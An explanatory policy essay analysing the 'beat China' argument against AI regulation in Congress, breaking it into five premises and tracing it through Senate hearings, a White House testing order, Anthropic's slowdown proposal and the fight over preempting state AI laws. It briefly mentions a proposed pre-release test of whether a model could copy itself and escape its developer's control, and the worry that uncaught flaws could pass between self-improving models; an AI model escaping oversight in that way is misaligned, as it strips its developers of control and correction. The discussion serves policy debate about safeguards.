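# The "beat China" argument against AI regulation in the US Congress

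## What the argument says and what it is used against

The China argument is the claim that the United States should reject or override domestic rules on artificial intelligence because they would help China win an AI race. Members of Congress and AI companies have used it against proposals as different as a halt to AI development and state consumer-protection laws. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters on September 15, 2026, that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because "then we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Johnson meant a pause in building AI, but in most of the congressional debate since 2025, "moratorium" has meant a fixed-term ban on states enforcing their own AI laws.

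### The five premises

Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. **Stakes.** The country that leads in AI gains lasting power from leading.
2. **Closeness.** China is near enough that a small delay matters. The usual measure is the lead: the time, in months, between a US model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it.
3. **Asymmetry.** China's developers carry lighter regulatory burdens than the proposed rules would put on American ones.
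4. **Drag.** The proposed US rules would slow US developers materially.
5. **Net benefit.** The speed gained by doing without the rules is worth more than the protection lost.

Conclusion: Congress should reject the rules or, where a state has already enacted them, override them.

Johnson addresses the stakes and assumes that the race with China is close. The argument also depends on the claim that regulation would slow US developers. That is obvious when the proposal is to halt development, but it needs to be explained when the proposal is to make a company publish its safety plan.

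A rough calculation shows how the premises fit together. Let V be what the United States would lose if China took the lead, p the amount by which a rule raises the chance of that happening, and B the harm the rule prevents. The argument succeeds against a rule when p × V is greater than B. The stakes premise makes V large. The closeness and drag premises keep p from being negligible, and the asymmetry premise is supposed to help. The net benefit premise is the inequality itself, so nobody can establish it by talking about China alone, because B depends on the rule.

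So what is left of the conclusion if a premise turns out to be false? That depends on which one.

The stakes, V, are largest under what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems will at some point do most AI research themselves. The pace of progress will then depend on how good a country's existing systems are, so the leading country will also move fastest and its lead will grow. It will use that lead to build weapons and defenses that no rival can match. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the writers the paper cites, thinks it plausible that in such a rapid takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The paper contrasts this with a "replacement doctrine", in which AI automates much of human work without letting one country prevail over the rest. If this second doctrine is right, V shrinks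 to something like market share plus an ordinary military advantage. The argument then becomes the familiar complaint that regulation costs an important industry money, and Congress would weigh an AI rule much as it weighs a rule for cars.

If the closeness premise fails because China is far behind, a small delay does little harm, since losing three weeks matters much less with a two-year lead than with a two-month lead. The closeness premise is also in some tension with the stakes premise. A rival who is always a few months behind and always catches up is evidence that leads in AI do not last, which is a problem for the claim that leading brings lasting power. Believers in the dominance doctrine reply that leads are short-lived only until AI takes over the research, and that a few months will then matter enormously. This reply is coherent, but it means that the record of past leads can neither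 confirm nor refute the stakes premise in this form.

The claim that regulation would restrict American developers while their Chinese competitors face no such limits matters less to the argument than its prominence in speeches suggests. A US rule that delays American developers by a month does so whatever Beijing requires of its own companies. But if Chinese developers keep pace under comparable rules, that is some evidence that such rules do not slow development much, and it makes it less likely that American restraint would go unmatched.

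Drag matters more than any other premise to the fate of a particular bill. If the bill would not slow anyone, p is close to zero and the argument gives no reason to oppose it, however high the stakes. Some senators who fully accept that there is a race say that regulation need not slow the US. Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, said in September 2026 that Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead", according to *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made a similar argument the same week in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). Thune's remark implies only that some harmless rule is possible, and leaves open whether any bill now before the Senate is harmless.

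The net benefit premise can be false while the other four are true. A rule may cause a substantial delay in a close and important race and still do more good than harm. Sen. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants to race China and to regulate the most capable models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear material do slow their industries down, so Hickenlooper seems to be rejecting net benefit rather than drag. The dominance doctrine is vulnerable on this premise because, as Amadori and colleagues note, it assumes that whoever builds a superhuman AI can control it. People who expect the same rapid progress but doubt that assumption see no benefit in arriving first, and they have more reason to support a rule that provides extra time as the race gets faster.

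### What there is to reject or override

Opponents of a federal AI rule start with an advantage because they win if Congress does nothing. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, although members had introduced dozens of bills in both chambers by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Late that month, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

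Many of the contested federal proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some would require developers only to publish safety plans. Others would require the developer or the government to test a model before its public release. The strictest would require a developer to get a government license to build or release certain models. These requirements would slow developers by different amounts, and a speaker who says that "regulation" would hand the race to China has not said which requirement would do so.

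Meanwhile, states have passed their own AI laws. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) lists California, New York, Utah and Texas among the states with something to lose from a federal ban on such laws. Under the constitutional doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a whole subject. To stop state regulation, its opponents therefore need Congress to pass a law. In 2025 they sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted almost unanimously to strike it from a budget bill.

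Preemption may or may not come with federal rules to replace the state ones. A House draft by Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a text that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm) and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A member who cites China in support of the Senate text has accepted that federal rules may slow AI development somewhat, unlike a member who cites China in support of preemption without federal rules.

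### Three versions of the argument

Speakers use the same words for at least three different claims.

One version is that any delay is fatal. In a CNN interview on September 13, 2026, Johnson answered a question about regulation by warning that "China will overlap us", according to *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026). This version relies almost entirely on the stakes being high and the lead short enough that any delay is reason to reject a rule, whatever the rule does. Johnson did not hold to it consistently. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that Johnson's objection in the same interview was to Congress "imposing some sort of emergency moratorium", and that Johnson said the thing had "got to be done right". Two days later Johnson said of the AI companies, "If they want to slow it down, they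 should." A voluntary slowdown shortens the lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Companies may well know better than Congress which delays are worthwhile, and be able to reverse mistakes faster, but that is an argument about the competence of government and would apply equally if China had no AI industry.

A second version of the argument is that having to comply with many differing state AI laws at once, which opponents call a "patchwork", slows the innovation needed to beat China. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that a patchwork of rules risked "undermining America's leadership position", and Google asked for "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". The objection is that the laws differ, not that they are strict, so a single strict federal law would fully resolve it. This version therefore supports uniform rules but gives no reason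 to prefer having no rules.

Sanders and Schneier, who oppose preemption, reply that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have managed under local regulation, and that AI companies already comply with European rules more burdensome than any the states have adopted. This is good evidence that the largest companies can comply with state rules, but it does not show how much time compliance takes them or how a company with twenty employees would fare.

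The third version of the argument is that European-style rules are the danger. Announcing a Senate hearing in May 2025, Sen. Ted Cruz of Texas said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Rep. Brian Babin, also a Texas Republican, argued in an op-ed, *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin 2026), that the race depends on smart policy and not on government control. This version opposes broad rules imposed in advance but leaves room for lighter ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked at the Cruz hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". This version depends little on China. If heavy rules have held back European technology companies, that would be a reason to avoid such rules even without a Chinese competitor, and competition with China would only make the mistake more serious.

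Evidence for one version of the argument does not support the others. A careful estimate of what fifty different state laws cost a company would strengthen the patchwork claim, but it would not help Congress judge whether a month of federal testing would make the US lose the race to China.

### Abiri's three assumptions

The fullest analysis of the argument's assumptions comes from a critic, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions that must all hold. The durable lead assumption is that a burst of faster development after deregulation creates a gap that rivals cannot quickly close. The low drag assumption, named for conditions after deregulation, is that rules impose enough cost or delay that removing them yields a real gain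 in speed. The net strategic benefit assumption, which Abiri also calls net security benefit, is that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty and lightly governed deployment takes away.

Abiri rejects all three. The second and third correspond closely to the drag and net benefit premises. The first, durable lead, is a demanding form of the stakes premise, and Abiri uses closeness mainly as evidence against it, since a lead is not durable if Chinese models catch up within months. Asymmetry is not on the list. Abiri thinks Beijing also trims its rules for speed, though more narrowly and without giving up control of content, and the "mutually" in the title refers to this. Omitting asymmetry makes the list less useful for assessing speeches in Congress, because what China requires of its developers can be checked.

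Abiri, who drew up the list, opposes the argument and describes an extreme form of it. In Abiri's summary, believers hold that each extra month of speed outweighs "any risk reduction" from oversight and that the reward is an "unassailable lead". Few senators would endorse that view. A moderate supporter can claim only that a lead of about a year is useful while it lasts, and that a particular bill offers too little protection to justify the delay. Abiri partly concedes that the lead need not last, allowing that the sacrifice "might prove rational" if a single year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. Even if the extreme form is refuted, the moderate form still has to be judged bill by bill.

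### The argument before AI

Technology companies used the same reasoning in Congress before anyone there was debating AI models. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a leak of user data, and a photographer captured his open notes during a break. The notes on breaking up the company called US technology companies a "key asset for America" and said "break up strengthens Chinese companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018). Zuckerberg's spoken testimony was milder. He told the senators that Chinese internet companies were a "strategic and competitive threat" that American technology policy should take into account, according to Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points*. The notes included the stakes and a kind of drag, though the concern was losing size, rather than speed as it is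 now. They didn't address net benefit, since they left out what a breakup might do for users or competitors.

The argument returned when Congress took up antitrust bills aimed at the largest platforms in 2021 and 2022. The best known, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have stopped those platforms from favoring their own products over those of rivals who depend on them. In September 2021 a group of former national security officials wrote to House leaders that such bills would help foreign competitors displace American companies. The following month Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told senators that Facebook understaffed its counterespionage team and that Chinese actors were using the platform to watch Uyghurs around the world. Fortune (2021) presented her testimony as a blow to Zuckerberg's "China defense". That was fair, because a large American company that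 competes with Chinese firms can still be useful to the Chinese state. The Act cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2022 but never reached a floor vote. It is hard to say how much the China argument contributed to that, since the companies were also warning that the bill would damage privacy and popular services.

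## Its use against federal safety rules and licensing

At first the China argument did little to discourage talk of strict AI rules. On May 16, 2023, sixteen months after the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the platform antitrust bill, one of its subcommittees held the first of a series of hearings on AI. Sen. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who led the subcommittee, said the hearings were "intended to write the rules of AI". The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them".

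### Altman asks for a license

Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were in charge. Altman proposed three, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the license. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards.

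When Sen. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where licensing should begin, Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that went into a model. But he preferred one based on a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating what people believe. Smaller companies, open-source developers and academic researchers would fall below the threshold and face lighter rules.

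Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, liked the idea and compared it to the license needed to build a nuclear power plant. Marcus wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI and resisted a new agency, though she acknowledged that some tools might need a license.

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who wanted an agency, asked Altman what could go wrong with one. Altman first said that an agency might hold American companies back so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", then that the rules might crush startups. He thus stated a premise of the "beat China" argument, that regulation could slow American companies, at the same hearing where he asked for licensing. He treated the danger as a reason to design the agency carefully. He had also told the senators that his worst fear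 was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and someone with that fear will accept some delay to prevent the harm.

Blumenthal did use China against one proposal, a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. An open letter had called for the pause that spring. Blumenthal said that "we have adversaries that are moving ahead" and that he would worry about "a flat stop sign", but in the same remark he endorsed "safeguards and protections". Altman also opposed the pause, though he didn't mention China. He said that audits and safety standards were what mattered, and that OpenAI had already waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it.

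Marcus, who had signed the letter, offered a way to have strict rules without falling behind. He distinguished research, "which surely we need to do to keep pace with our foreign rivals", from releasing a product to 100 million people. A developer could keep training its next model while outside reviewers examined the last one, so a review before release need not slow research. This is a good answer to the drag premise but an incomplete one, because companies learn from their users. Altman made that point to the Senate two years later, when he said people using a product for their hardest tasks set off "positive feedback loops" that good chips and good models alone could not match.

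Other senators brought up China as a problem that regulation had to solve. Durbin pointed out that an American agency would have no say over AI from abroad. Graham said that no world body would get AI right "if you don't do something about the China part of it". Both worried that other countries would not match American restraint, a concern close to the asymmetry premise, but neither concluded that the United States should refrain from regulating. Altman replied that the United States could use its power over the chip supply chain to help set standards that other countries would have to join.

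### "AI nationalism" in the Judiciary hearings

The subcommittee held five more hearings through 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed all six, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, marked passages that expressed a general view of the technology, and grouped the passages into themes. Three views recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are doing necessary work for the country when they build AI, which carries American values and interests with it. Leach calls the third view "AI nationalism" and argues that industry witnesses laid it out, that senators adopted it, and that it closed off criticism.

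Some of the quotations clearly use the China argument or something close to it. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, asked senators to balance concerns about security and abuse "against preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". This assumes that rules slow developers and that the lead is small enough to lose. Dally also said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" and that software can go anywhere in the world at the press of a button. Leach classifies this as an argument from inevitability, but it also supports the idea that American restraint would achieve nothing.

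Rijul Gupta, the head of the company Deep Media, used China in the opposite way, as an example of a country with too many rules. He warned the senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place", arguing that a state-driven approach seriously harms the public. If Gupta is right that China has too many rules, the asymmetry premise is doubtful, because Chinese developers would carry the heavier burden. Both warnings support light regulation, which may be why nobody at the hearings seems to have noticed that they conflict.

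Leach's quotations do not fully support the larger claim that the theme served to defend "unfettered" development. Leach quotes Altman's remark that no new law should stop innovation at smaller companies. In the Senate Judiciary Committee record, Altman makes that remark at the start of an answer to Ossoff, then says that the most capable systems should "be licensed in a very intense way". Leach also quotes Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, as saying that China insists on AI that reinforces the values of its Communist Party. Coons had just said that Congress must not be as late to regulate AI as it was with social media, and he went on to ask whether it should follow the European Union's approach to regulation.

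Leach presents representative quotations without counting how often each theme appeared, so a reader cannot tell how much of the testimony concerned AI nationalism. Leach also writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels about half of them as industry. The study is good evidence that talk of an American lead and American values was present from the start, but weaker evidence that this talk kept Congress from acting.

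### The Commerce hearing of May 8, 2025

By May 2025 Republicans controlled the Senate and President Trump had returned to office. Ted Cruz, now chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, called a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) said the hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed innovation and secure American dominance. The witnesses were Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data center company CoreWeave, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

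Cruz opened by saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. But he presented the committee with a choice between American freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe". He described China as a rival that invests heavily and did not say what rules, if any, its developers work under.

Cruz's evidence that regulation slows technology also came from Europe. He said the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, thanks almost entirely to technology and shale gas and oil. European firms receive only 6 percent of the world's funding for AI startups, a tenth of what American firms get, and he cited a European Commission report that attributed this to regulation. The startup figure is somewhat relevant to AI policy, but the growth figure has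 very little relevance because shale explains part of it, and thirty years of differences in capital markets, energy and much else explain the rest. Neither figure measures the cost of requiring a handful of large developers to test their models.

Cruz also mocked nonbinding government guidance on best practices for implying that engineers "lack the intelligence to responsibly build AI" unless officials help them, and said that companies had been foolish to support it. This is an objection to paternalism and does not depend on competition with China.

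Cruz asked the witnesses how harmful it would be to winning the race if America followed Europe and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman answered. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarized this as rejecting proposals to make developers vet their systems before release. Cruz's question was somewhat narrower. It concerned approval by government, and its wording was loaded. Still, Altman had asked for government approval before release in 2023, when he proposed a licensing agency and tests that a model must pass.

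Altman's reasons had little to do with vetting. He spoke of restrictions on training data, the need to build infrastructure and make chips in the United States, and products that people want to use. He was more direct later, when Sen. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said OpenAI staff had a running joke about announcing a great new feature "not available in the EU", because of the long process there before a model can be released. The delay hurts European users, who get the product months late, but it doesn't show that the process slowed OpenAI's work on the model. A review that delayed the American launch would hurt the company more than a late European launch, because its home market supplies much of its revenue and experience, but Altman did not make that case.

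Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, objected that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, that "some policy is good", but that it could easily go too far. He explained his change of mind by saying, "as I've learned more about how the world works, I'm more afraid". China does not explain the change very well, because in 2023 Altman had already named the risk of falling behind it. The best-known Chinese advance since then was DeepSeek's release of a strong, cheap model in January 2025, and when Cruz asked how important that had been, Altman called it "not a huge deal". His audience, however, had plainly changed. The senators of 2023 had competed to suggest new agencies, while the chairman in 2025 regarded even voluntary guidance as a trap.

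### Standards and five words

Some witnesses were less cautious about government than Altman. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked each witness whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards for AI. "I don't think we need it," Altman said. "It can be helpful." Su, Intrator and Smith said yes.

Cantwell used the race with China to argue for standards. "We are going to move fast because we are going to set standards," she said in her opening remarks, also quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*. Her example was the internet, where common protocols let everyone build on the same foundation. Intrator agreed that standards give an industry a common vocabulary "which allows for acceleration". If they are right, the premise that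 government action slows AI development is false for at least some kinds of action. Cruz was unpersuaded and said that "standards" is often a code word for regulations.

Both had a point, because they were talking about different things. In her opening remarks, Cantwell discussed standards for selling American chips abroad and for how buyers would keep China from getting them, and her internet examples were technical protocols. A protocol that lets two systems exchange data speeds up work in a way that a test for dangerous abilities probably does not. Altman argued that industry should work out the standards first and government could adopt them afterwards, since a bad standard adopted too early "can really set things back".

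Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, raised a point that the China argument usually omits. He asked whether other countries would write their own standards without consulting the United States if it adopted none. Smith thought they would and pointed to privacy, where Congress had never passed a general law, Europe had passed two, and most American companies of any size now followed the European rules at home because it was more efficient. "You cannot be in the game if you do nothing," Smith said. He wanted Congress to act but was not asking for much, having warned a little earlier that preapproval requirements would slow innovation.

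The witnesses' answers to one question suggest what their companies cared about most. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, asked for five words on what they needed from government to win. Smith wanted more electricians and "broader AI education", Intrator wanted it to be easier to "build large things", Su wanted policies that would help the industry "run faster", and Altman asked for "supply chain-sensitive policy". No witness asked for safety rules, which is unsurprising given the question, but none asked for relief from them either. The regulatory delay Smith described in the most detail was a federal wetlands permit for data centers, which he said took 18 to 24 months, compared with six to nine months for state and local permits.

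The speakers on May 8 repeatedly stated some premises of the China argument and barely mentioned others, as the quotations in Lima-Strong show.

| Premise | What speakers said |
| --- | --- |
| Stakes | Cruz: the country that leads "will shape the 21st-century global order". When Sen. Dan Sullivan of Alaska asked whether the race was a huge issue of national and economic security, the witnesses nodded. |
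| Closeness | Altman: the US is ahead by "not a huge amount of time". Schmitt: China is perhaps two to six months behind on language models. Sen. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming: the lead is shrinking to about six months. |
| Asymmetry | Nobody described China's rules for developers. Lummis: China "appears to be fast-tracking AI development". Altman: people will choose a product whose maker is "not stymied in the same way". |
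| Drag | Cruz: Europe's economy. Altman: late launches in the EU. Smith: preapproval "would really slow innovation". |
| Net benefit | Nobody compared the cost of a delay with the harm a rule would prevent. Schatz came nearest, saying that "we need to understand what we're racing for". |

The most important omission was the net benefit of regulation. Several Democrats described harms. Ed Markey of Massachusetts talked about biased algorithms in mortgages and hiring, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota talked about faked images of real people. But neither they nor the Republicans who talked about the race with China weighed those harms against the race, so a senator could have left the hearing without knowing whether a given rule's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

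### A testing order, cancelled and revived

In May 2026 President Trump cancelled a planned executive order on testing AI models before release, citing the American lead in AI. In June he signed an order with 30 days of voluntary testing instead of 90.

The lead is an argument against testing only if it is small or easily lost, so a speaker who appeals to it needs to say how long it is and how much of it the tests would use up. Testing under the order is also voluntary. A developer that thinks it cannot spare the time may decline, though it might lose government contracts or public trust by doing so. OpenAI told the Senate in 2023 that it had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, so 90 days is not long by the industry's past practice. Competition has become much fiercer since then, and a company could reasonably want a shorter period now.

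Between May and June, the White House changed how much delay it would accept, though the stakes of the race stayed the same, so in practice the dispute was over delay. Testers will probably find fewer problems in 30 days than in 90, so the revision reduced the protection as well as the delay. Whether that was a good trade depends on how quickly testers make useful discoveries, and knowing the length of the American lead isn't enough to decide it.

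At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, members of both parties cited China as a reason for safeguards. A powerful rival can be a reason to give American systems more protection, so the number of times members mention China would be a poor measure of how many of them oppose regulation.

### The call for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). This was Altman's third position in little more than three years, after he asked for licensing in 2023 and warned against prior approval in 2025.

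Speaker Johnson's reply that a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its edge over China rests on two unstated premises. The first is that China would keep going while the United States stopped. This premise matters more here than it does against a testing rule, because if both countries slowed down together, the lead would stay roughly the same, and a supporter of a slowdown can answer Johnson by proposing that. Johnson would presumably reply that Beijing could not be trusted to comply, and the disagreement would then be about verification. The second premise is that no harm a halt might prevent would justify losing the lead.

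Senators Warner and Thune argue that the US can adopt sensible safeguards without losing the race to China. Their view is easier to defend than either a halt or no rules, but it avoids the hard case of a safeguard that works only because it takes time.

Amodei put forward such a safeguard in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The essay outlines legislation that would require the leading developers to assess risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block training it judged too risky. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so Johnson's objection to halting development does not apply to most of the proposal.

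The China argument is much stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Risk assessments and resident evaluators can work alongside a company's engineers, and if they are competent they may take little time. A power to block training does not slow a company until the government uses it, although a company might hold back from ambitious projects for fear of a veto. The waiting period is a deliberate delay, and it applies to research, so the distinction Marcus drew in 2023 between research and release does not answer the argument here. Under the dominance doctrine, in which AI takes over AI research and the leader pulls further ahead, research is the worst place to lose two or three months.

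The best argument for the wait comes from the same doctrine. If each model builds a stronger successor, a flaw that nobody catches in one may pass into the next, and people will have less and less time to notice it. Anyone who cites the speed of automated research against Amodei's plan has to explain why that speed is a reason to worry about China but not about the models.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, raised a different objection. Axios reports that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules that would serve its own interests. The worry is neither new nor partisan. At the 2023 hearing, Marcus warned that heavy burdens could leave only big companies in the market, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee. Rules that only a rich company can afford to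 follow would protect Anthropic from smaller American competitors, whatever happened in China. The charge is weakest against the waiting period, which would bind Anthropic as one of the few companies able to build such models. It is stronger against testing and reporting duties if they also apply to smaller developers. The charge concerns who benefits from a rule and doesn't address whether the rule would make anyone safer.

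John Hickenlooper supports the race with China but has moved toward strict regulation of AI. At the Commerce hearing in 2025, the Colorado Democrat asked Altman only whether voluntary evaluations by qualified outsiders might help, and Altman agreed that external testing had caught things OpenAI had missed. By November 2026 Hickenlooper wanted to treat the most capable models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, while still racing China. Graham had made the nuclear comparison in 2023, and Altman himself had told Schatz that airline passengers want to trust that somebody has done the safety testing. Aviation is the more useful comparison for Hickenlooper, because the United States certifies every new airliner before it carries passengers and still has one of the world's two largest airliner makers. But certifying an airliner takes years, and Hickenlooper has not yet said how long a review he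 would accept for an AI model.

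## Its use against state AI laws

From May 2025, Republicans in Congress also tried repeatedly to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Six days after Cruz's Commerce hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium as part of H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill that President Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill.

*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a joint letter from state legislators and Gary Marcus, quotes the bill's key provision, under which no state or locality "may enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Because the ban covered enforcement, it would have suspended existing laws as well as blocking new ones. The term "automated decision systems" covered much more than chatbots, including software that scores loan and job applicants.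 The bill made exceptions for laws that ease the use of AI, for laws that treat AI like any other technology and, in the version the House passed, for provisions that carry criminal penalties. It set no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have suspended.

An Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on May 21, the day before the House vote. Its chairman, Rep. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, said that heavy-handed regulation would turn AI leadership over to China, The Washington Times (2025) reported. He also said that longstanding consumer laws already regulate AI. If existing laws cover most harms, suspending the state AI laws gives up little protection, which would support the net benefit premise.

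Rep. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, replied that the ban would block laws that were already protecting people. Obernolte told the critics to "read the freaking bill", saying that states could still enforce any law that did not specifically target AI. He was right about the text, but this only partly answers Schrier. A state could still sue a lender whose software discriminated, because discrimination in lending is illegal whatever tool the lender uses, but it could not enforce a law that made the lender check such software for bias beforehand. States write such laws because they think suing afterwards is too slow or too difficult.

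The House passed H.R. 1 on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The vote is poor evidence of members' views on the moratorium, which took up a few paragraphs in a bill of about a thousand pages on taxes, Medicaid and border security. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

### The case for overriding the states

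Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave the fullest defense of the moratorium at the May 21 hearing. He said American developers risked being squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" and a "Sacramento Effect", in which companies follow the strict rules of Europe or California everywhere because that is easier than building a separate product for each place. Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in less than five months. Thierer asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different definitions, compliance duties and liability threats. He argued that a "learning period" free of such rules would give the market time to grow and let American companies "compete against China and the rest of the world".

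Small firms would suffer most because much of the cost of obeying a law does not depend on the size of the company. Every firm has to read the statute, decide whether it covers the product, document that decision and watch for amendments. If this takes one full-time employee, it uses a twentieth of the workforce at a company of twenty people but a negligible share at a company of twenty thousand. Each additional state requires repeating part of the work, and more of it when the states define terms differently. R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*, published after the moratorium failed, cites a survey that found 57 definitions of "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision system" in state proposals from 2024. A small firm may respond by staying out of a state or dropping a feature, but these losses are hard to count because nobody keeps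 a record of products that never appeared.

Some Democrats also worried about state AI laws. Gov. Jared Polis of Colorado signed his state's AI law in 2024 while warning that it would create "a complex compliance regime", and he later endorsed a federal moratorium. Gov. Ned Lamont of Connecticut complained of a "patchwork quilt of regulations". Neither remark, as Thierer quotes it, mentions China, and the governors' concern would make sense even without competition from China.

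The harm to small firms is less connected to China than Thierer suggests. When senators talk about the race, they mostly mean frontier models, and the handful of companies that build those can afford lawyers. Thierer could reply that a country gets its economic and military power from using AI widely, that small firms build many of the products people use, and that one of them may be a frontier developer in ten years. These points are plausible, but they describe a loss over many years, which fits poorly with the claim that a lead of a few months is about to vanish.

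Bill counts are also a poor measure of what companies have to do, though a fair one of legislators' interest in AI. Most bills die, and the state legislators' letter mentions advisory councils and grant programs among the measures that states have enacted. R Street counts more than 240 pending bills in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois, about a quarter of the national total.

The two halves of Thierer's complaint are also in tension. If companies everywhere follow California's rule, they face one demanding standard rather than fifty different ones. The objection is then that Californians are making policy for Texans who never voted for them. That is a serious complaint about self-government, but it does not depend on competition from China.

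In testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee in September, Thierer (2025) made a tighter argument that separated frontier models from other uses of AI. He said Congress should bar states from regulating frontier developers because such rules affect the whole country, and because state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal officials. He wanted NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety of those models instead. On bias, he would stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments in advance, but let them punish harmful uses afterward under general laws. States would also keep a role in how the police, schools and election officials use AI.

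The point about classified intelligence is the best link between preemption and foreign rivals, because a state regulator may have no way to know what a hostile government could do with a particular model. But it supports federal oversight of frontier models, which the May 2025 moratorium did not include. In September, Thierer himself allowed for new "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements.

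### The internet tax precedent

Thierer's main precedent for a moratorium was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states and localities from taxing internet access and from placing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. The ban first lasted three years, and Congress repeatedly extended it before making it permanent in 2016. R Street says that the "stunning growth" of digital commerce followed this act and the Telecommunications Act of 1996. That growth also followed cheaper computers, faster connections and heavy venture capital investment, so the sequence alone does not show how much the tax ban contributed.

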